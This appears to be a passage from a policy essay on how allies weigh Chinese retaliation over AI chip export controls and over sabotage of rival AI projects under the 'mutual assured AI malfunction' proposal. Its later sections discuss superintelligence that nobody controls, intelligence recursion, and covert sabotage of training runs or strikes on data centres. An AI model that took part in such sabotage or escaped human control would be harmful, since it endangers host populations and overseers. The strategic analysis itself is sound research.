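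Some governments also sought safety through better relations with Iran. The UAE and Iran agreed that they needed to "turn the page", although Gargash warned that trust could take decades to rebuild. At the Manama conference, Bahrain proposed a regional security framework that Iran could join if it respected its neighbours' sovereignty and gave up the use of force, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Bahrain Calls for Regional Security Framework Open to Iran* (2026). Two weeks later, Iran fired drones at the American bases in Bahrain. It was the first attack that Bahrain's air defences had intercepted since September.

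## How allies have handled AI chip controls under threat of Chinese retaliation

No government has openly attacked a rival's AI project, although some analysts have proposed sabotage. The closest evidence of how allies would respond to such an attack comes from trade. Since 2022 the United States has asked its allies to help limit China's supply of the chips used for advanced AI, and China can punish those allies by cutting off minerals, parts or access to Chinese customers.

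The American controls cover the most powerful AI processors, the fast memory they use, and the machines that make both. The Netherlands and Japan build many of those machines, South Korea makes most of the memory, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors.

These allies ought to have more power over chip controls than the Gulf states had over bombing. An air force can often use another runway, but no other company makes machines as advanced as those of ASML, the Dutch firm that dominates lithography (printing circuits onto silicon). However, Washington can get around an ally's refusal with its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over goods made anywhere in the world with even a little American technology. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024), in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, report that American officials had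 held back from using the rule against close allies, who considered it draconian, but would not rule out using it.

### South Korea and the THAAD dispute

The allies already knew how China could retaliate. In July 2016 South Korea and the United States announced plans to deploy THAAD, an American missile defence system, to defend against North Korea. China objected, partly because the system's radar might reach into Chinese territory and weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

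Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate, provided land for the THAAD missile defence system in a swap with the defence ministry. By August 2017 Chinese officials had closed 74 of its 112 supermarkets in China, mostly citing fire safety, according to The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute*. Officials also told travel agencies, reportedly by word of mouth, to stop selling group tours to South Korea. Chinese visits fell by almost half that year. Beijing denied organising any of this and blamed public anger.

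Estimates of the cost to South Korea of China's retaliation over THAAD vary widely. The Hyundai Research Institute forecast that South Korea would lose 8.5 trillion won ($7.5 billion) in 2017, about 0.5 percent of its GDP, while China would lose 0.01 percent of its own (Customs Today's *South Korea, China to be affected by THAAD fallout*). AsiaNews' *Beijing retaliates against South Korea's economy over THAAD* gives a worst case of 17 trillion won. The Hyundai institute also put lost tourism revenue at about $15.6 billion, which is not directly comparable with its forecast because revenue is not the same as GDP.

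South Korea's exports to China nevertheless rose by almost 15 percent in 2017, and the value of its chip exports there more than doubled. According to the Asan Forum, Chinese factories could not easily replace Korean chips, whereas Chinese tourists could easily go to Japan or Vietnam. China therefore punished industries it could do without, such as tourism.

On 30 October 2017, a week after the THAAD system was complete, South Korea announced the "three noes", saying it would accept no more THAAD batteries, join no American regional missile defence system, and form no three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. China had obtained some promises about the future, but South Korea kept the existing battery that China had objected to.

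### Japan and the minerals Toyota needed

In 2023, under American pressure, Japan announced export controls on 23 items used to make chips, according to eNCA's *Japan unveils export control plans for chip equipment*. Japan's rules were less strict than the American ones, but China called them an abuse of trade policy. According to Domino Theory, China responded to the American, Dutch and Japanese controls by restricting its exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

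In 2024 Washington also asked that Japanese companies stop repairing restricted machines already in China and that Japan match a new round of American curbs. Chinese officials told their Japanese counterparts several times that further restrictions would bring severe economic retaliation. Toyota privately warned Tokyo that China might cut off minerals that carmakers need. The fear was reasonable, because China had suspended exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, during a maritime dispute in 2010.

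American officials worked with Japan on a plan to secure other supplies of minerals. But in October 2024, two senior members of Congress warned the Japanese ambassador that Washington might impose its own curbs on Japanese companies if Tokyo did not act, according to The Japan Times (2024).

In April 2025 Japan announced export controls on more than ten further items, including some chip-testing equipment, and China promised "necessary measures" in response (Bloomberg Government's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025)). Hamamoto (2026), who writes about trade compliance for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, counts four rounds of tightening between July 2023 and February 2026. The Chinese threats may have delayed or softened the second round, but they did not prevent it.

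China did later punish Japan, as Toyota had feared, but over Taiwan rather than chip controls. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Two months later China banned exports to Japan of any dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that might strengthen Japan's armed forces. The ban could affect an estimated 40 percent of China's exports to Japan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Xi Is Testing Japan's Ties With Trump in Latest Trade Battle* (2026). In June 2026 China barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

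The cuts in mineral exports have hurt Japan most. China exported no dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths used in electric car magnets, to Japan in the first months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). In the first nine months of the year, shipments of yttrium oxide fell from 887 tonnes to 18, according to Chinese customs data cited in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026).

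China also targeted Japan's chip suppliers. In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 percent from importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to coat chips with thin films. China's official reason was that Japanese companies were selling it too cheaply (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical*). Chinese chipmakers use this chemical themselves, and in 2017 China left such supplies alone. Beijing may now think that Chinese producers can replace some of the imports.

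This campaign shows that China is able and willing to cut Japan off from minerals. It is weaker evidence that China would do so over chip controls, because Beijing threatened this in 2024 but did much less when Japan tightened its rules the following spring. Takaichi has not withdrawn her remark about Taiwan despite a year of punishment.

### ASML's licences and the Nexperia dispute

The Dutch government controls ASML's exports through licences. It has never let the company ship China its most advanced machines, which print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and it let a licence for one lapse in 2019 after American lobbying. In 2023 it criticised new American restrictions but began requiring licences for the next most advanced machines, and it has tightened the rules several times since, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). Around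 the start of 2024 it withdrew part of a licence, which stopped some deliveries to Chinese customers.

The Netherlands has been much less willing to stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's most advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are still allowed to, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The machines need constant attention, so both companies keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate them and replace parts. Servicing can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

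China's harshest action against the Netherlands concerned Nexperia, a chipmaker that makes no AI chips. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen but owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and it mass-produces simple chips for cars and household electronics. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister took powers over the company under an emergency law that no government had used since 1952. The ministry accused Nexperia's Chinese chief executive of improperly moving technology and money abroad, which he denied. A court separately suspended him.

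China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Honda had to stop making some vehicles, and Mercedes-Benz was among the companies looking for other suppliers, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). China eased the block after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order and called China's steps "a show of goodwill".

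The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure (DutchNews.nl, 2026), but American policy was part of the problem. The ministry says in *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) that it had been trying to win Nexperia an exemption from an American rule that extends trade restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

The Dutch government suspended its use of an exceptional power within eight weeks, and chip shipments resumed under an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The Dutch did not give up everything, since in February 2026 the court kept the chief executive suspended and ordered an investigation of the company.

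### South Korea's chip plants in China

South Korea's exposure is unusual because its chipmakers make some of their chips in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. Chinese officials could close these plants with the kind of inspections that shut Lotte's supermarkets. They had good reason not to in 2017, when China badly needed Korean chips, but that reason will weaken as China's own memory makers improve.

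Washington can cripple South Korea's chip plants in China because they depend on American equipment. The US export controls of October 2022 would have cut off that equipment, so Seoul asked for exemptions. It received one for a year and then, in 2023, one with no end date. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the open-ended exemption with approvals that last a year. South Korea now has to keep both Washington and Beijing content to keep the plants running.

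Seoul has mostly bargained over these exemptions instead of writing controls as broad as Japan's. In December 2024, the United States restricted sales to China of the fast memory used in AI and applied the rule directly to chips made in South Korea. Seoul lost its say in the matter, but it could tell Beijing that the decision was not its own.

Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export blacklist in 2025, but it is a poor test of whether economic threats work. China already threatens Taiwan with war over its sovereignty, and a dispute about chips would add little to that threat.

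### Where the allies stand in late 2026

The main dispute now concerns an American bill, the MATCH Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in April 2026. It would give Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing. If they did not, the United States would impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule. A company that ignored them could face fines or lose access to American technology.

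Members of Congress want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which would make it much more likely to pass. After complaints from industry, they softened it slightly by dropping a ban on selling one type of etching tool anywhere in China, though Chinese chipmakers already could not legally buy those tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*.

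The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November, "We will not simply be told what to do." He objected that the MATCH Act also covers equipment that cannot make AI chips, and promised to keep resisting even if Congress passed it (Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026)). Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of European trade ministers. By 5 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

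The European Union's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that Europe's controls worked and that there was "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He may be right about the machines the controls cover, but his claim doesn't address the American complaint about servicing, which ASML can do in China without breaking any Dutch rule.

| What Washington wanted | What Japan and the Netherlands did | Result |
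|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chipmaking equipment | Both adopted narrower controls in 2023 | Compliance, with dilution |
| More equipment on the list | Both added items in stages | Compliance, with delay |
| No servicing of restricted machines in China's advanced factories | Both still allowed it in 2026 | Refusal in practice |
| Full alignment within 150 days, as the MATCH Act would require | The Netherlands is campaigning against the bill | Open refusal by one ally |

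The allies have thus complied with most of what Washington first asked for and resisted the parts that would hurt them most. They can also point out that Washington has been inconsistent. ChinaTalk notes that the US government has not substantially updated its own chip controls since December 2024, and has argued over whether to let China buy some fairly advanced American AI chips. An ally has less reason to risk Chinese retaliation for a policy that the United States may trade away.

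Allies have successfully refused to follow American export controls before. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. ASML would find it harder to defy an American order, because its machines contain American technology that the American government could cut off.

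### Fear of retaliation or interest in sales

Governments will delay controls whether they want to protect their exporters or fear China, so reluctance alone is not enough to identify the motive. Suppose, again in invented units, that tighter controls would benefit an ally by 10. The ally sees a 0.9 chance of Chinese retaliation, which would do 10 units of harm, and its toolmakers would lose sales worth 3. Its expected loss is 12 (9 + 3), so it refuses. It would accept if there were no sales to lose, because the expected loss would be 9. It would also accept if new mineral supplies cut the harm from retaliation to 6, because the expected loss would be 8.4 (5.4 + 3).

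Toyota provides the clearest evidence of fear of retaliation. It does not sell chipmaking machines, so it had no such sales to lose and worried only about how China might respond to the controls. American officials took this worry seriously enough to help with Japan's mineral supplies. Japan later tightened its controls. That help may have persuaded it, but so may Washington's threats against Japanese companies at the time.

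The commercial motive is easier to see in the Netherlands. The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Germany, which backed the Dutch, is home to two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. Dutch ministers are fighting the law, but if they feared only Chinese retaliation, they might quietly welcome it, because it would let them tell Beijing they had no choice. Lost sales and national pride seem a simpler explanation for their opposition, though they may doubt that China would accept the excuse.

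The Dutch government's public arguments may understate how much it fears retaliation. Ministers would invite more threats by saying that Chinese threats had influenced them, and an appeal to sovereignty sounds better at home. The Nexperia dispute was only a year old when Sjoerdsma spoke, and the government knew how quickly China could stop a car factory.

The toolmakers ASML and Tokyo Electron both sold much more to China after the United States imposed its controls in 2022, because Chinese companies stockpiled the less advanced equipment they could still buy. Japanese sales reached a record in 2024 (Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*). Partial controls suited the allies because Washington got some of what it wanted while allied companies kept most of their customers.

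The allies' commercial reason to resist Washington may weaken. Combined sales to China by Japan's five largest chip-equipment makers fell by 10 percent in the financial year that ended in March 2026, the first such fall, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'* (2026). Nikkei attributed the fall to Beijing's support for its own industry, while the Chinese experts in the Global Times article blamed Japan's controls. If China replaces foreign machines anyway, the allies will have fewer sales to protect.

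American motives are also mixed. American toolmakers have complained for years that their foreign rivals are allowed to do work in China that American companies are not. The MATCH Act would remove that disadvantage and also slow China's chip industry.

### How trade retaliation differs from shelling

China's threat to Japan in 2024 resembled the hostage threats that Schelling described. Beijing named the behaviour it wanted to prevent, and it could hurt an industry unrelated to chipmaking machines. But trade retaliation does far less harm than artillery or missiles. In the earlier example, a neighbour expected to lose 40 units from retaliation for a strike, while the ally here expects to lose 9. Allies facing the smaller loss have mostly gone along with Washington, which is consistent with the calculation once American pressure is included.

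An ally can also recover from most of the damage. Car factories restart when the parts arrive, and a protector can make up for lost trade with money. Companies can also prepare. China's tungsten restrictions have hurt Mitsubishi Materials less because it already gets about 70 percent of its tungsten from recycled material. But ending dependence on China takes a long time. Fourteen years after the 2010 crisis, Japan still bought 63 percent of its imported rare earth metals from China, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*.

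Allies should expect China to carry out trade threats more often than North Korea carries out threats of bombardment, because trade retaliation is milder. North Korea has threatened Seoul with artillery for decades without bombarding it, since an attack would probably start a war that could end the North Korean government. China can hold up a shipment, deny that it is punishing anyone, and release the goods when it gets what it wants.

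Chinese export restrictions can also harm the United States, which North Korea's artillery could not reach. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China restricted exports of seven rare earths to American and other foreign manufacturers. Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan, although the dispute was between Washington and Beijing. Trump and Xi later made a deal that covered both rare earths and Nexperia's chips.

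A protector that can bargain with the target can get an ally's supplies restored, but it may settle its own dispute with the target first. According to the *Straits Times*, China's restrictions on Japan seemed designed to hurt it without provoking the United States. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Tokyo had asked Washington to press China to ease the restrictions. China's foreign ministry replied that they were lawful and meant to stop Japan from rearming, according to the *Global Times* article "Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions" (2026).

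## Whether states near an AI power would block, join or be bypassed

Export controls slow a rival's AI work by limiting what it can buy. Some analysts expect governments to go further and damage a rival's AI projects directly. An ally that helped could lose much more than its supply of minerals. No government has openly tried this, so any account of how allies would behave is inference, mostly from the nuclear and trade cases.

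The best-known proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

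A government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival might control it and dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Either danger gives the government a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A rival that expects this has less reason to race ahead, so the threat alone might deter it.

### From espionage to strikes on data centres

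The proposal's attacks escalate in steps. The proposal does not discuss what each step would require from an ally near the target, so the right-hand column of this table is an estimate.

| Step | What the attacker does | Help it would probably need from a nearby ally |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out how far the rival's project has got | Little, perhaps a listening post |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoils training runs, the long computations that produce a model | None |
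| Overt cyberattack | Disables a data centre or its power supply openly | None |
| Physical strike | Destroys data centres with missiles or bombs | Possibly bases or airspace |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks or threatens things unrelated to AI | Bases, ports and support in a wider war |

Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that it also suits an attacker unsure whether those steps will be enough. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

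Hendrycks especially wants to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to disrupt it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not consider retaliation against the attacker's allies. It discusses Taiwan as the maker of the chips that AI depends on, but not as a place where China could retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect cyber sabotage to cause little diplomatic trouble. That is plausible for a hidden attack on a training run, but much less so for a missile strike.

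In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Five months later, a war began in which Iran fired more missiles and drones at the UAE than at Israel. If the comparison is sound, a plan for sabotaging AI projects needs to cover what would happen to the target's neighbours.

### What critics say about retaliation

The American and Chinese governments might not dare to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

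Mazarr, of RAND, raises a more practical objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven advances, so no single moment would justify starting a war. He would rather have the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI work, while each makes its own infrastructure harder to disrupt.

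Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Governments that cannot see what a rival is doing may attack too early. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They think inspections and a known sequence of steps would make such a war less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the same concern about states that cannot rely on cyberattacks. It also predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making powerful AI easier to build.

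MIRI's doubts about sabotage may matter most to an ally. MIRI expects sabotage to slow an AI project without stopping it. A developer that notices interference can restart training from an earlier saved copy, and can cut the power before malicious code reaches most of its machines. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit. In tabletop exercises, people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. An attacker that wanted more than a delay would have to threaten other things the target values, which is the most dangerous step and the one most likely to harm an ally.

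Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts the chance that MAIM will have a real effect at about 25 percent, the product of three estimates. The first is a chance of about 70 percent that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, there is a 60 percent chance that it will sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

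His model has only two countries, and MIRI's essay explicitly leaves aside cases in which a third state makes the threats. Allies could change the estimates, though it is hard to say in which direction. A government might hold back out of fear for its allies. But the target might also retaliate more readily if it could hit an ally instead of a nuclear power's own territory.

### Which states would be within reach

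If the United States attacked a Chinese AI project, China could most easily hit back at Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Its conventional missiles can reach all three, and Japan and South Korea host large American bases. As far as is publicly known, the Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads. A Chinese government that wanted to retaliate without starting a nuclear war would therefore have a strong reason to choose targets in Asia.

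The same allies could also be in danger if China attacked first to stop an American project. In a chapter on deterring such attacks, Karl Mueller of RAND lists chip factories, data centres, power stations and researchers among the possible targets (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats the destruction of chip supply chains as one of the more extreme forms of sabotage. Since American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan and South Korea, China could do great harm to an American project without attacking the United States itself, and the ally would then suffer the first attack as well as the retaliation.

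Mueller suggests that a country could protect its AI industry by building spare capacity, including in allied countries. This would make an attack on any one site less useful, but more allies would then have sites worth attacking. For those who favour MAIM, Delaney's list of measures includes building data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. The United States has plenty of empty land for this, but Taiwan and Bahrain have very little.

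Iran has already shown that an enemy can reach American-owned data centres abroad. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, its drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that drones or missiles struck all three, but Amazon said that drones directly hit two sites in the UAE and that one landing nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain (*Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, Fortune, 2026).

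The damage disabled two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's UAE region. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of Amazon's size. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026).

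The attack disrupted banking, payments, taxi and food-delivery apps, and business software. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American armed forces use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The armed forces did not say whether the attack had affected them. The publicly known disruption therefore fell on ordinary customers, many of them presumably in the host countries, and any harm to the American war effort is unknown.

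The episode shows that a host country can suffer for having American data centres on its territory. It doesn't show what the host's government would do if Washington wanted to sabotage a rival's AI, because nobody had attacked an Iranian AI project. A host has some influence because it can refuse land or electricity for the next data centre. It might withhold this new kind of access if hosting the most advanced AI work seemed likely to attract missiles.

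### The calculation when AI threatens everyone equally

The earlier example with invented units can be adapted to AI. An attack again lowers the project's chance of success by 0.3 and has a 0.5 chance of provoking retaliation, which would do 10 units of harm to a distant power and 80 to a neighbour. A superintelligence that one government controlled, or that nobody controlled, might threaten distant countries as much as near ones, in which case both would lose the same amount if the project succeeded.

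If that loss is 100 units, the distant power favours an attack and the neighbour opposes it, as in the original nuclear example, even though the AI endangers them equally.

The neighbour also favours the attack if the danger is great enough. Its expected loss from retaliation stays at 40 units however harmful the AI would be, but its expected gain from the attack grows with that harm. The gain exceeds the loss once the AI would do the neighbour more than about 133 units of harm.

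A cyberattack on banks or power grids can do as much harm to a distant country as to a neighbour of the AI power. If retaliation would do 80 units of harm to either country, both have the same interests. When each has 100 units at stake from the AI project, each expects to lose 10 overall by attacking, so neither wants to. If the stake rises to 200, each expects to gain 20 and both want to attack.

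| Case (invented units) | Distant power | Neighbour | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would cost each 100; retaliation costs 10 and 80 | 30 − 5 = +25 | 30 − 40 = −10 | Neighbour blocks the attack if the distant power needs its help; otherwise it is bypassed |
| AI would cost each 200; retaliation costs 10 and 80 | 60 − 5 = +55 | 60 − 40 = +20 | Neighbour joins |
| AI would cost each 100; retaliation costs each 80 | 30 − 40 = −10 | 30 − 40 = −10 | No attack to block |
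| AI would cost each 200; retaliation costs each 80 | 60 − 40 = +20 | 60 − 40 = +20 | Neighbour joins |
| Covert sabotage; AI would cost each 100; retaliation costs 10 and 80 | 10 − 1 = +9 | 10 − 8 = +2 | Neighbour is bypassed and may not mind |

The last row assumes that covert sabotage only delays the project, lowering its chance of success by 0.1, and that secrecy cuts the chance of retaliation to 0.1. The neighbour then gains slightly even if nobody consults it. But the gain disappears if the chance of retaliation is above 0.125, so it depends heavily on the attacker keeping the sabotage secret.

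### Why exposed states might block an attack

If a Chinese AI project endangered the whole world, a successful attack on it would protect an ally such as Japan no more than it would protect Canada or Brazil. But Japan would be much more likely to suffer the retaliation, so even a Japanese government that took the danger seriously could reasonably ask why its own cities should bear most of the harm.

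It might also doubt the danger. In 1994, analysts could estimate how many bombs North Korea might make from its reactor fuel, but analysts today have no similar way to measure how close an AI project is to giving its owner control over other countries. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find one another's progress harder to track than supporters of MAIM admit. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge gradually, an ally could always say that the decisive moment had not yet come.

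Most governments also regard training an AI model as ordinary, legitimate work, and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney think that attitude would have to change before MAIM could work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change. They argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence is aggression, so sabotaging it would be self-defence.

An ally's treaty obligations could depend on whether an AI training run counts as an armed attack. South Korea is obliged to help the United States only against an external armed attack, and a Chinese training run would not be one under any ordinary reading. If governments came to see it as one, South Korea would find it harder to refuse to help.

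Allies could refuse bases and airspace for a physical strike, as in the nuclear cases. Taiwan and South Korea can also influence Washington through the chips they supply. An American president would find it difficult to punish Taiwan for objecting to a strike while American AI companies depended on its factories. But Taiwan could hardly stop selling to those companies, since it relies on the United States for its defence, so it would more likely object in private and ask for more time.

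Uncertainty about AI might make those private requests more effective, as Trump's indecision seems to have done for the Gulf rulers' appeals in 2026. If evidence about a rival's AI stayed ambiguous for months, a president might be undecided for most of that time. But a president who believed a recursion had begun might think there was no time to listen.

### Why they might join, or lead

Taiwan asked for attacks on China's nuclear plants in the 1960s, and it might have even more reason to fear a Chinese lead in AI. China claims the island and could use a large lead in AI to overcome Taiwan's defences or keep the Americans away. The United States would lose influence in Asia, but Taiwan could lose its self-government. In the calculation, this greater loss can outweigh even retaliation that falls much more heavily on Taiwan than on the United States.

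The fear that nobody could control a superintelligence applies whoever builds it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a country began a recursion, even its allies would be "gravely concerned". Japan or South Korea might therefore want to stop an American project as well as a Chinese one. In the nuclear cases, by contrast, allies never feared that an American bomb would act on its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has proposed that countries act on this fear together. In a 2023 *Time* article, which MIRI quotes, he called for an international agreement to stop the development of the most advanced AI. Members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the ban. Such an agreement could give middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea or Germany, a share in enforcement, which MAIM leaves mostly to the superpowers.

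Acting together could also make retaliation easier to bear. Suppose the target can do only 80 units of harm in total, and four neighbours with 100 units at stake join the attack. If the target spreads the harm evenly, each loses 20. With a 0.5 chance of retaliation, each has an expected loss of 10 against a gain of 30, so all four favour the attack. But the target would probably not spread the harm evenly. It could inflict all 80 units on one country as a warning to the others, much as China singled out Japan for trade restrictions in 2026. The group would need to agree beforehand to compensate whichever member the target chose.

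Airstrikes by middle powers on China or the United States are hard to imagine. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a country with nuclear weapons can answer any sufficiently serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war, and that advanced AI will not change this. A coalition of middle powers might be able to bomb a data centre in a small country without powerful allies, but it would need other methods against a nuclear power.

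Withholding supplies might work better than an airstrike. MIRI recommends stopping dangerous AI work much earlier than MAIM would, by limiting the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These limits would be easier to monitor than the progress of a secret research project. They would depend on the countries that supply the chips and the machines used to make them, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These countries would lose sales and could expect trade retaliation, but a refusal to sell is much less likely than an airstrike to start a war.

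In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a more modest "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would set common standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and companies would comply or risk losing valuable markets. The cartel would not try to prevent superintelligence, but a group of middle powers that wanted to do so could use the same threat.

If the middle powers withheld supplies to stop an American project, they would be defying their own protector. Washington could apply its export rules to their companies, as it has threatened to do over chipmaking machines, or become less willing to defend them. Fear of losing American protection would probably keep Taiwan, and perhaps South Korea and Japan, out of such a group. Without Taiwan's factories, the group would lose much of its power over chip supplies.

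A neighbour may also be tempted to leave the attack to others, since it benefits from a successful attack whether or not it helped. Suppose that staying out lowers the chance of retaliation from 0.5 to 0.3 for the neighbour with 200 units at stake. If its help would make no difference to the result, it gains 36 units by staying out (60 − 24) and 20 by joining (60 − 40). It does better to join only if its help would lower the project's chance of success by more than a further 0.08. A country that controls an essential part of the chip supply might meet that condition. One that could offer only a public statement of support would probably keep quiet and hope that the attack worked.

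Mueller notes that a multinational AI project without China might still reassure Beijing, if the Chinese believed that America's partners would restrain it. Allies that joined might lower the chance of a Chinese attack without having to sabotage anything.

### Why they might be bypassed

An attacker can sabotage a training run over a computer network or by bribing an employee, without using an ally's runway or airspace. Consulting the ally would risk a leak, so the attacker would have good reason to say nothing.

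A state would not need an ally's approval to prepare an attack either. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands already spy on their rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Launching the attack might not require any troop movements, evacuations or requests for bases that would alert the ally.

The ally might be content not to be told, because it could then honestly deny taking part. During the 2026 war, Gulf governments had to explain to Iran why they had American bases. A government that learned from the news that a Chinese AI project had been sabotaged would have less to explain, provided Beijing believed that it hadn't known beforehand.

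Mueller observes that attacks small enough to conceal or deny are also likely to have smaller effects. If they only delay the project, the attacker has to repeat them. If each round of sabotage had a 0.1 chance of provoking retaliation, the chance that at least one of five rounds would provoke it would be about 0.41 (1 − 0.9⁵). A neighbouring state might tolerate one such operation but not a long campaign, although it may not know about either.

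An attacker can therefore bypass an ally most easily at the start, when the ally has least reason to object. If sabotage failed and the attacker moved on to missiles, it might need help from the government it had not informed. By then the target could already be preparing to retaliate, and the ally might conclude, as some Gulf governments did in March 2026, that stopping halfway was the worst result. The ally would then support a campaign it would have opposed at the beginning.

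### How AI differs from the nuclear cases

It was clear that the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but the victim of AI sabotage might not know who was responsible, or even that the failure was deliberate. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, so a target might blame the wrong government. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent no matter who causes the loss. That may be true for the country building the AI, but a neighbour still has to worry about being blamed for sabotage it didn't commit.

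An ally would also have trouble proving that it took no part in a cyberattack. A Gulf state could at least close its airspace and announce that it had done so, but a country cannot easily show that none of its computers, cables or intelligence officers were involved. Promising to stay neutral might therefore protect an ally even less than it protected the Gulf states.

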